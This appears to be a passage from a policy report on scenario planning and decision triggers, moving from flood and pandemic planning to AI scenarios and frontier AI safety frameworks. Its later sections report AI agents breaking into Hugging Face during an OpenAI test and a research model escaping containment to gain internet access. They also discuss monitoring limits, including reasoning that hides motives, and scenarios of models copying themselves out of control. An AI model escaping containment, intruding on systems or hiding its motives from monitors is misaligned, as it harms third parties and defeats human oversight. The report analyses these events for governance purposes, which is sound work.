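Waiting for confirmation reduces false alarms but takes time. If the ministry's monthly test gives a false alarm one time in ten, and the errors are unrelated, three in a row would happen by chance one time in a thousand. The ministry could spend up to 42 months on confirmation in the slow scenario, but less than five in the fast one, even with the quicker nine-month construction.

People also misread signals that don't fit what they expect. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a submarine captain who heard explosions on December 7, 1941, and assumed workers were blasting a new road from Pearl Harbor to Honolulu. They also describe a better process at the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the armed forces. Each quarter, 15 experts cut a list of about 100 signals to the 20 or 30 most relevant and debated them with managers. The agency noticed early that companies' adoption of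 radio tags for tracking goods was slowing, and adjusted its logistics.

The people who have to act on a trigger can soften it even after it has fired, and whoever calculates the signpost can affect whether the trigger fires. The states on the lower Colorado River agreed in 2007 to take less water whenever forecasts put Lake Mead below 1,075 feet at the start of the next year. The Bureau of Reclamation declared the first shortage in August 2021, and the cuts began the following January. A year later, the Bureau counted 480,000 acre-feet of water that it was holding upstream as if it were in Lake Mead, which kept the lake, on paper, above the next trigger at 1,045 feet. The Bureau had a fair reason, because it had held the water back itself to protect a dam upstream.

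Plans can also lack an owner or a budget. The Environment Agency's partners said they needed clearer roles, which matter because the agency doesn't own many of the walls upstream of the barrier. The agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary (outcomes)* now lists who should do what and by when, including an investment strategy by 2025. The IET, a British engineering institution, reported a funding gap in the plan, which was estimated to cost £16 billion.

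Finally, planners can keep postponing the expensive step. At each review they find a new study worth waiting for, and smaller projects make the delay look productive. This happened at the ministry that waited year after year to learn the pace of AI progress. A trigger would have prevented it only if it had included a date, such as "build by the third year unless tests show that attackers have stalled". The ministry would then have had to build even if it still had no answer by that date.

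### Action, or a respectable form of delay?

Triggers can paralyze decisions or improve them, and their record is better for smaller steps. The Thames plan led to repairs, new works and earlier deadlines, and the Colorado trigger produced cuts that the states might otherwise have fought over for years. There is much weaker evidence that triggers lead to a single large, unpopular commitment, such as a £20 billion barrier. No trigger in the Thames or Dutch plans has yet led to one, though until recently neither plan called for one so soon.

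A plan's documents can help show, before any trigger fires, whether the plan is an excuse for delay. If they don't say how long the measure takes to put in place, nobody can check whether the trigger would fire early enough, and the trigger commits the organization to little more than reconsidering. Having already paid for something that shortens the lead time, such as designs or land, is a good sign, because an organization that only wants to delay has no reason to spend money on being ready. An honest review should also sometimes bring dates forward, as the Thames review did, so a plan whose dates only ever move back is probably an excuse.

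After a trigger fires, the most useful evidence is how long the agreed action takes to start and whether anyone changes the trigger before then. Researchers could collect plans with written triggers and count how many triggers fired, how many led to action on time and how many were changed. They would also need to compare these results with those of similar organizations that have fixed plans. Haasnoot and colleagues quote the warning that watching a single plan over time can't prove that a planning method works "unless there is a competing parallel plan".

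Flood planners may wait decades for enough triggers to fire to provide a record. The capability thresholds that AI companies set for their models work similarly but can be crossed within months, so they could provide one much sooner.

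## How governments have used wide scenario sets, before and with AI

The Dutch and British flood plans each have an agency whose job is to keep using them, which most government scenario exercises lack. More often, a government office publishes a set of scenarios, runs some workshops and hopes that ministries will use them. Governments are now doing this for AI, so it matters how often such exercises have changed decisions.

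### What reviewers found

For the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND gathered 52 studies relevant to how well scenarios work. They found "little compelling evidence" for the large claims people make about them. Lempert helped develop robust decision making, so he was not a hostile reviewer.

Only one of the studies measured how organizations performed. In two British industries, water supply and IT consulting, companies that used scenarios tended to have higher profits and returns on capital. But this may be because companies with money to spare were more likely to pay for scenario exercises.

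The evidence on governments was thinner. A comparison of four exercises on climate change found that people mostly used the scenarios for further modeling, though they could also help frame public debate. A review found that foresight work had limited relevance to practical policy decisions. The reviewers also found little research on whether long-term analysis leads to decisions that serve long-term goals, so they could not report how often it changed decisions.

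Some of the scenario sets were narrower than they looked. A US commission that warned of a major terrorist attack before September 11, 2001 examined 20 sets of national security scenarios and found that they mostly extended current worries into the future. Another study compared 22 scenario exercises and found that only 11 included any abrupt break with the past, and only four of those were meant to support a decision. None of the exercises that relied on computer models included a surprise, so simulating thousands of futures may not produce one either.

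The reviewers attributed much of the difficulty to how governments work. A company's scenario team usually knows which managers it is working for, but a government team may have a dozen ministries as clients, each with different goals. Staff at a Dutch planning institute held three contradictory views of what their scenario axes meant and finished the project without settling on one. Scenarios worked better when their users helped build them, particularly at the beginning and end. But the reviewers warned that no technique can fix an organization driven by short-term concerns.

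Their suggestions included a permanent center for long-range forecasts and watchdogs that report on how the government responds to them. Volkery and Ribeiro, two of the agency's staff who worked on the review, discussed these institutional conditions in *Scenario planning in public policy* (2009). The Netherlands comes closest to this ideal. Several public bodies there publish scenarios regularly, and officials use them for national water policy, according to the PBL Netherlands Environmental Assessment Agency's *Using scenarios for environmental nature and spatial planning policy* (2019). The Dutch flood plans therefore had institutional support as well as a good method.

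### A set with a gap in the middle

From 2005 until Covid-19 arrived, British officials ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most serious potential civil emergency. They planned for each risk using a "reasonable worst-case scenario", a bad but plausible version of events. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, published in July 2024, shows that they had two such scenarios for infectious disease in people.

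| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from another new disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

In the influenza scenario, half the population fell ill. In the other, which officials based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003, no more than 10,000 people did. Officials assumed that influenza would spread whatever they did, so they planned to cope with the sick and the dead. They assumed that basic contact tracing would stop the other disease while the outbreak was still small.

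Nobody wrote a scenario in which a new disease reached pandemic scale and contact tracing was still worth trying. In the two existing scenarios, mass testing and tracing would have looked wasteful, because they couldn't stop the influenza and were far more than a SARS outbreak needed. The missing scenario could have made them look worthwhile. The Inquiry concluded that, because of this gap, officials gave too little thought to the skills, technology and infrastructure that kind of pandemic would require.

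Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning secretariat from 2016 to 2020, gave the best argument for a small set of scenarios. She told the Inquiry that nobody could plan for everything, and that her staff lacked the capacity to work through multiple pandemic scenarios, so they aimed to build general capabilities and adapt them quickly. This is a reasonable way to use limited staff, but it only works if the scenarios lead planners to build the right capabilities. The missing scenario had recent precedents, since SARS and MERS, both coronaviruses, had appeared within the previous two decades. Britain's chief medical officer and two former chief scientific advisers supported using a range of scenarios.

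The Inquiry already knew which disease had come. It agreed that influenza was, and still is, the greatest pandemic risk, and that it was rational to plan for influenza and for a small outbreak, but the mistake was to plan only for those two.

More scenarios wouldn't have been enough. From 2008 to 2019, official risk assessments repeatedly mentioned a national plan for SARS, but the government did not produce one when the Inquiry asked, and the Inquiry doubts that it existed. In Northern Ireland, the health department's risk register for 2018–19 warned that the health service might be unable to respond to an emergency, but the Inquiry heard that the department lacked the resources to do much about it.

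This is a strong case against using a narrow set of scenarios, but it can't show what a wide set would have achieved. Before 2020 the British government had a plan and wasn't paralyzed, but its confidence in that plan made the gap harder to see.

### What the government changed afterwards

In the third of its *Inquiry Recommendations*, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls on governments to stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a range of scenarios for each kind of risk. They would also consider how emergencies combine, and how to prevent them as well as cope with them. The Inquiry wants governments to give less weight to likelihood, since unlikely disasters need plans too.

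The government had already begun some of this in its classified 2022 risk assessment, which included more general scenarios for pandemics and new diseases. In January 2025 it told the House of Lords that it accepted the recommendation on risk assessment, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes debates.

In a July 2025 progress update, the UK government (2025) promised to review its method from late 2025, looking at how to refer to additional scenarios "more prominently". It had also started work on a pilot with the Royal Academy of Engineering to assess how well the country could respond to a broader range of scenarios. The government rejected a separate proposal for a single national strategy with a wide range of scenarios for each type of emergency, calling it unwieldy. It preferred to rely on its general resilience plan and internal plans for each catastrophic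 risk.

Mentioning extra scenarios more prominently is a weaker commitment than planning with them. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national assessment still leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and those that officials expect to occur less than once in 100,000 years. The government has moved faster on testing its ability to respond. Its 2026 review covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a red team, a group assigned to find weaknesses, challenged the results.

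### Five official futures for AI

The British government has also written a wider set of scenarios for AI. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published on June 15, 2026, describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade.

| Scenario | What AI can do | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Limited adoption, few jobs lost outside certain sectors, defenses contain most harm |
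| Open Frontier | Same as Slow Burn | Freely available models nearly match the best ones, which spreads both the gains and the misuse |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most work, and allies agree on safety standards |
| Transformation Economy | Same as Augmented Growth | Companies replace large numbers of office workers, and most of the profits go abroad |
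| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Countries race, neglect safety, and lose control of systems with hidden goals |

The office built its first set in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five uncertainties, such as how capable AI becomes and how far countries cooperate, and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They removed those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and voted for the five most varied and informative. For the new set, the office kept the method but added job losses as a sixth uncertainty and scored each one from 1 to 5.

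The pairs of scenarios with similar technology are the most useful part of the design. Slow Burn and Open Frontier both score 1 for capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier only 2. A police force that compares them can see that slower progress wouldn't necessarily protect it from AI-assisted crime.

Six scores from 1 to 5 allow 15,625 combinations, so five scenarios leave out most of them. The office generally assumes that more capable AI leads to wider use, but it admits that this could be wrong. If laws, costs or public distrust hold employers back, very capable AI could arrive without many people losing their jobs. A ministry that tested a retraining program against only the five published scenarios would miss that possibility. The pandemic planning had a similar gap, because it always paired two assumptions and nobody asked what would happen if only one of them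 held.

Removing incoherent combinations has a similar risk. Some research in the European Environment Agency's review suggests that standard scenario methods tend to exclude surprising developments because they look inconsistent at the time.

The office intends the scenarios as a shared starting point for departments to adapt to their own subjects. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists the steps the office recommends. A team should ask how it would meet its objectives in each scenario, what it would monitor to tell which one is coming, where its plan fails, and which changes help in several scenarios. It can also pick a future it wants and work backward to the actions that would lead there. These steps are sensible, but none of the six involves estimating how long a response would take.

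In her foreword, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, writes that departments have used the earlier scenarios to stress-test policies, but she doesn't name a policy that changed. Her statement is weak evidence that the scenarios influenced policy, because a department can run a workshop without changing its plan. But governments rarely publish the drafts they drop, so a useful stress test could easily leave no public record.

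The report isn't a statement of policy, which also limits what the set can do. It leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that departments can test their own ideas. A new prime minister would therefore find no policy in it to repeal or carry out. The set's survival depends on whether officials keep using it and the office keeps it current. The office drew up the first set in 2023, published it in April 2025 and replaced it 14 months later.

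### Turning many futures into a list of capabilities

Mengesha and colleagues think the British scenarios describe possible worlds but not what the government would need to be able to do in them. They propose instead capability-based planning, which comes from defense and emergency management. Planners work through many crises, list the capabilities each one requires, and look for those that help in many of them.

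They start with four threats: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each threat they choose three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the harm is intended, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations of answers. Choosing the questions first makes it harder to fill the set with one person's main concern. Of the 15 scenarios that US emergency planners used in a similar exercise, 12 were about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

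A capability here is an action applied to a target, such as containing an AI model that is already in use. Raters ask whether it applies in a scenario, whether the government could use it in time without special preparation, and whether anything else could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.

How a government ranks its capabilities depends on what it wants from them. Suppose a coordination team is moderately useful in all four of the crises a government considers, while a legal power to shut down data centers is useless in three but stops the fourth. A government that wants to be somewhat prepared for every crisis would rank the team first, while one that only counts capabilities that can stop a crisis would rank the legal power first.

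In the pilot, the abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most ranking rules. When only decisive capabilities counted, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%. For some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities the team rated had no substitute, so a single gap could make the response fail. Existing institutions seemed better prepared for biological and cyber crises.

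If most rules lead to the same ranking, governments could start building the top capabilities before they agree on how likely each crisis is or how much risk to accept. This would reduce paralysis, because adding scenarios would mainly change the order of the list. A capability can rank high without being useful in every scenario, so being unhelpful in one wouldn't rule it out.

But the pilot is far too small to establish this. The team itself rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and calls the results illustrative. General capabilities such as coordination also tend to look useful in every scenario, partly because they are vague. "Mobilize institutions" could mean a phone list or a staffed crisis center, which have very different costs.

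Counting scenarios has the same weakness as satisficing, because near-duplicates inflate the count. Fixing the questions in advance limits this, but the choice of questions still affects the count. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe one. It found that each scenario fits at least two of the five British futures, though most are closer to Take-Off than to Slow Burn.

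Hammond's worry about capacity applies here too. With eight scenarios for each threat, rating 65 capabilities would take 2,080 separate judgments, each with several parts, and reliable results would require many raters. The researchers say they stopped at 13 because they were short of working hours. They suggest giving each expert only some of the cases, with enough overlap to check whether experts agree, and they have tried using language models as raters.

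### Triggers for AGI

Capabilities take time to build, so a government also needs to know when to start. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, considered forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. (Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

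The forecasts vary widely and have changed quickly. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median date for the full automation of labor was 2116.

Sarma and colleagues advise agencies to prepare for forecast scenarios without first agreeing on how likely they are, as defense planners do for a war over Taiwan. They also want agencies to set triggers for reassessing their plans and to base each kind of action on the evidence relevant to it. Safety measures should depend on what AI can do, while help for workers can depend on changes in the job market.

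They give two examples of triggers that would mean agencies should revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. The first is that AI systems can complete several-week software projects on their own, and the second is that AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

AI models may already have reached the software trigger, which is set at tasks that take a person two working weeks, or 80 hours. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, a group that tests AI systems, of the longest software tasks that leading models complete about half the time, rated by how long they would take a person. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months. Getting from 12 to 80 hours takes less than three more doublings, so at that pace models would have reached the trigger around the end of October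 2026.

That extrapolation is rough, and the test tasks are better defined than real projects. A model that succeeds half the time also might not count as able to do the work. RAND's summary doesn't specify a success rate, so two agencies could disagree about whether the same results met the trigger. Writing "80 hours, at an 80% success rate, as METR measures it" would prevent most of that disagreement.

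The research trigger is harder for outsiders to check. Sarma and colleagues say that AI companies can best track how much of their research is done by AI, but may not want to share the figures for fear of competitors and regulators. They recommend that companies agree on standard measures. Until then, a government that relies on this trigger depends on companies to report figures that could lead to more regulation.

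On this rough estimate, an agency that adopted the software trigger as soon as the review came out in April 2026 would have had about six months before the trigger was met. That is enough time to rewrite a planning document, but hardly enough to pass a law and hire inspectors. Even then, the trigger would only prompt the agency to reconsider its assumptions.

### What players did in RAND's games

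Games are another way to test whether a government is ready. Sytsma and three RAND colleagues ran 26 tabletop games between April 2025 and May 2026, which they report on in *Infinite Potential* (2026). People from government, business and civil society worked through a crisis caused by advanced AI. The games used two scenarios, one about an economic crisis and one about business and civil society.

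In nearly every game, players warned that AGI could eliminate entire categories of jobs very quickly and overwhelm the safety net. The RAND team concluded that the disruption could outpace every tool the government now has. It also collected the players' views on what capabilities and prepared responses the government would need.

The games' design partly produced this conclusion. Players started from a future in which advanced AI had caused a severe crisis, so it isn't surprising that they found existing programs inadequate. Repeating the two scenarios 26 times is useful for showing how different people respond to them, but it doesn't make the scenarios any likelier. The players' agreement is informed opinion, and many had probably followed the same public debate. They also didn't have to face voters or find the money.

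Games expose practical gaps better than written plans do. A plan can say that "the government" will support displaced workers, but in a game somebody has to say which agency would pay them and under what law. If no one can answer, the organizers have found a specific gap to fix. RAND's review of forecasts suggests that planning for harder scenarios often produces responses that also work in easier ones, which would justify playing severe scenarios first. But a program designed for mass unemployment might be too expensive for a mild downturn, so planners should check each response against milder scenarios too.

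Researchers could also use games to run the missing experiment on whether wide scenario sets cause paralysis. RAND could randomly assign half of its groups to prepare with one scenario and half with five, then give all of them a crisis that none had prepared for. It could record how long each group took to make its first binding decision and ask outside experts to rate the decision.

### The case for one detailed story

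The best-known AI scenario, *AI 2027*, isn't part of a set. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four coauthors published it in April 2025. It describes in detail how AI companies automate their own research and build superhuman systems within about three years. The story follows a single sequence of events until it splits into two endings, one in which the race continues and people lose control, and one in which the leading company slows down.

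Kokotajlo and his coauthors argued that writing out a whole sequence makes writers notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss. The writer of a month-by-month story can't just say "governments respond" and has to decide which government does what and what its rivals know at that point. They also argued that concrete predictions let people check later who was right. A set of five futures without probabilities is almost impossible to prove wrong. They invited others to publish competing scenarios and offered prizes for the best.

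US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read the story. That is strong evidence that it got attention from people in power, especially since it is long and technical, but it doesn't show that the story changed any decision.

A single story such as *AI 2027* also invites readers to treat it as a forecast. The coauthors considered 2027 the most likely year for superhuman AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later. Many readers will remember only the date in the title. British officials had a similar problem with their worst-case scenarios. After the 2009 swine flu pandemic, an official review reported unease that people might read such a scenario as a prediction. The conjunction fallacy probably makes this misreading more likely for a story as detailed as *AI 2027*.

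Organizations that publish several scenarios mostly argue that a single story doesn't test a plan well. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published five scenarios for advanced AI in 2025, ranging from a plateau to a takeoff. The Government Office for Science argues that contrasting futures expose blind spots and challenge prevailing expectations. In the earlier example, a planner who read only a story with fast progress and working regulators would choose the licensing law without seeing the scenarios in which it fails.

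A single detailed scenario and a wider set of scenarios suit different stages of a decision. Shell's managers paid attention when the planners presented a sharp, uncomfortable story about an oil disruption, and the planners kept two "phantom" scenarios to check whether preparing for it too early would be a costly mistake. A government could similarly plan for the dangerous future that *AI 2027* describes in detail, then test those plans in scenarios where AI advances more slowly or spreads more widely.

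Each approach also gives a reluctant minister an excuse. A minister can reject a single story entirely because one step seems implausible. The British set comes without probabilities, so a minister can point to its Slow Burn scenario and say that the costly measure may never be needed.

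## How AI companies plan, and which scenarios their rules leave out

A minister can leave a set of scenarios unused, but an AI company has to decide every few months whether to train or release its next model. The leading companies settle part of that decision in advance, in their frontier safety frameworks. Like the Thames flood plan, a framework ties actions to measurements, but it uses test results instead of sea levels. In 2026, a series of incidents at OpenAI tested one of these frameworks.

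### How a framework works

A company first sets capability thresholds, each describing something a model might be able to do that would make it dangerous. It then runs evaluations to find out whether a model has crossed any of them. Each threshold comes with safeguards the company must have in place and a rule for what happens if they aren't ready.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, has a threshold for AI that could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a chemical or biological weapon. The safeguards for this threshold include filters that block dangerous answers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the filters, and security for the model's weights. Anthropic first activated this level of protection in May 2025 for Claude Opus 4, as a precaution, because it could no longer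 rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

This trigger did lead to action, but eight days earlier Anthropic had narrowed the security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger at this level comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a few rogue employees would hardly affect. That may be right, but when a change comes so close to the deadline, outsiders can't easily tell whether it corrects the standard or just makes it easier to meet.

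OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can accept or reject. Google DeepMind sets "Critical Capability Levels" and uses early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that company policies share, though the details differ.

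The hardest threshold to test concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers it crossed if AI has plausibly doubled the normal pace of AI progress, or if the company expects it to. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed an earlier version of this threshold, but wrote in its update history that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" (Anthropic, 2026).

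The July 2026 update added that the threshold isn't crossed if AI makes research much faster but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define and that earlier, easier thresholds might be sensible. If the company waited to see progress double, it would have little time left to build the safeguards, so having them ready in time depends largely on its willingness to act on its expectations.

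### Rules that depend on rivals

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic replaced that promise in February 2026, and its policy now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally and unconditionally commit" to following the industry-wide recommendations.

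Anthropic made this change because of a scenario in which a careful company pauses and careless ones don't. The careless companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic writes that this hasn't happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix covers three scenarios:

| Scenario | What Anthropic commits to |
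|---|---|
| It has, or is about to have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with models that cross the research threshold, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety for its own models that cross the threshold, and delay if necessary |
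| A competitor, whatever its models can do, has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitment in the first row lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

The second row works like the unanimity rule, because the evidence has to be strong for every competitor. Suppose Anthropic has an 80% chance of getting strong evidence about each one, independently. The commitment then has a 51% chance of applying with three competitors and a 26% chance with six. Each new company at the frontier makes the commitment less likely to apply, even if that company is no more careless than the rest.

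The table doesn't cover the case of a single careless rival at the frontier. In that situation Anthropic can go ahead, partly by arguing that its own models add little to the risk others already create. If it does, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals' and what it has done to warn the public. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve.

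OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause. OpenAI may lower a requirement if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others did the same.

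People who favor such clauses can argue that a company would break an unconditional promise under enough pressure, so stating the condition is more honest. But the company itself judges how careless its rivals are, and it has a commercial reason to think the worst of them. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival helps, but it is easy to meet if the rival has almost none.

### What the rules cover

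Competition is the political scenario that the companies have worked out in most detail. Their published rules cover others much less well.

| Scenario | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A rival has no safeguards | May go ahead after a public explanation and, in some cases, board approval | May lower its own safeguards, on conditions |
| A safeguard fails | Monitoring and reporting, but no set response to an escaped or stolen model | Since August 2026, time limits for alerts and pauses |
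| A government seizes a model or demands weaker rules | No rule | No rule |
| A regulator disappears | Its own plans continue, but the industry recommendations lose their likely enforcer | The voluntary framework continues, and a separate legal one follows the law |
| War | Security against theft by states, but nothing on war itself | No rule |

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework is also about what models can do, and it has no rule for a seizure, the loss of a regulator or a war.

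The row on regulators shows one advantage of voluntary rules, which is that they don't end when a law does. But Anthropic thinks its industry-wide recommendations would work best if third parties decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Without those third parties, only each company's own plans remain. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with California's law and the EU AI Act and expects to update it as the requirements change, so it offers little protection if the requirements end.

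Companies may have unpublished plans for some of the scenarios their rules leave out. For example, a company could have a plan for a government takeover that would be awkward to publish if the company sells to that government. But other organizations can't prepare for a response they don't know about.

### The coordination gap

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety frameworks are strong on prevention but weak on what to do when prevention fails. They have clear triggers and named decision-makers, but these operate within one company and deal with one type of hazard at a time. Mengesha's examples of neglected cases include a cyberattack that disables safety systems in a biology lab, and a model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself.

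AI companies have little reason to fill the gaps in their plans on their own. They would pay for standby teams and slower releases, while everyone would share the benefit. A vague plan also leaves them more room to bargain with regulators.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel with rotating members would choose the scenarios, and a public authority would keep them in a library. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a statement of what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the filings, point out gaps and run drills.

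Suppose companies file plans for a scenario in which a copy of a model is running on rented servers. The developer plans to ask cloud providers to shut the copy down within an hour. A cloud provider plans to suspend customers only after its lawyers have reviewed the request, which takes two days. Each plan looks reasonable alone, and the conflict becomes clear only when someone compares them.

Organizations with good filings could receive lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts. Organizations could also post a bond and lose it if their trigger fired and they didn't act. However, the bond would give them a reason to write triggers that rarely fire, so the panel would have to judge the triggers as well as check whether organizations acted as promised.

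Mengesha answers several objections. Companies and governments won't want to reveal weaknesses to rivals, so only some participants would see the sensitive filings. Worldwide participation is unrealistic, but one country or a group of companies could start, using procedures that others could join later. Nobody could guarantee that organizations would follow their plans, but Mengesha thinks it is better to start with an imperfect system than to wait for a perfect one, because participants need time to learn.

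The paper also lists ways the registry could go wrong. The library could be too narrow to include new kinds of crisis or too broad for anyone to prepare properly, which repeats the earlier disagreement about scenario sets with more organizations involved. Organizations could also file plans they have no ability or intention to carry out, and the filings could create false confidence.

Some of the evidence fits the registry proposal imperfectly. Mengesha cites experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups had to invest enough to avoid a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when players didn't know where the danger point lay. Mengesha infers that uncertainty about what others will do discourages cooperation, and a registry would reduce that uncertainty. But the players' uncertainty was closer to not knowing how capable a model has to be before it becomes dangerous, and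 a registry wouldn't provide that information.

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published in September 2026, has since called for part of this, namely common measurements and incident-reporting protocols. Others would learn from these what had gone wrong, but with the registry they would also know beforehand what each organization planned to do about it.

### OpenAI's two pauses

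In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the response. OpenAI immediately paused the use of its frontier models in research clusters for any work that could run code or use tools that could reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI announced these measures on August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

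OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at the Critical level, and the company hadn't yet put any model there. It monitored the work it considered riskiest anyway, though not every training run or test in which models used tools.

The framework did cover another case. On August 7 OpenAI determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have Critical hacking abilities, and required extra monitoring whenever Astra used tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI therefore acted on a suspicion 25 days before it was sure. Triggers need to allow this when confirmation takes time.

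OpenAI also set time limits. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something worrying. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. These limits help only if the system detects the problem, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning, one of the things OpenAI monitors, doesn't always reflect its real motives.

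On September 20, a month after the announcement, a research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. A control meant to stop it failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. On September 28 it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

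OpenAI had already strengthened the barriers between its research systems and the internet in August, so this time it had considered the right kind of scenario, but its safeguard still failed. It also had no published test for when to restart training. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, reports that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this three days before the pause ended.

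OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes what changed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the barriers. The company has introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

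A system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and is built to do so even if the system itself goes down. But if the August time limits still apply, a dangerous run could continue for an hour before anyone makes that decision. OpenAI has removed this wait for one event, by having a training job stop automatically if monitors detect that it has reached the internet.

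These pauses are the best available test of how a framework works under strain, but the evidence is weak. Nearly all the details come from OpenAI, which chose what to disclose. No similar company without a framework had the same accidents, so nobody can tell how much the framework contributed. OpenAI was also under heavy public pressure. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke to the UN Security Council during the September pause, and the company announced that it was delaying its model a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump.

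### Fewer promises or wider plans?

One response to these events is to ask companies for a few firm commitments. Outsiders can check a simple rule, and a manager who wants to release a model on time can't easily argue around it. A firm rule can also make a company prepare early. Anthropic thinks its first policy had this effect, and wants its new public goals to do the same. In February 2026, for example, it set itself the goal of finding weaknesses in its filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward program combined, with a deadline of January 1, 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished in October, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met the goal.

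But companies can rewrite their firm rules. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had completed a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The next version of its policy allowed six months, because, Anthropic argued, the shorter interval led to rushed tests. Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause before the situation it now fears had arisen, so nobody knows whether it would have kept the promise.

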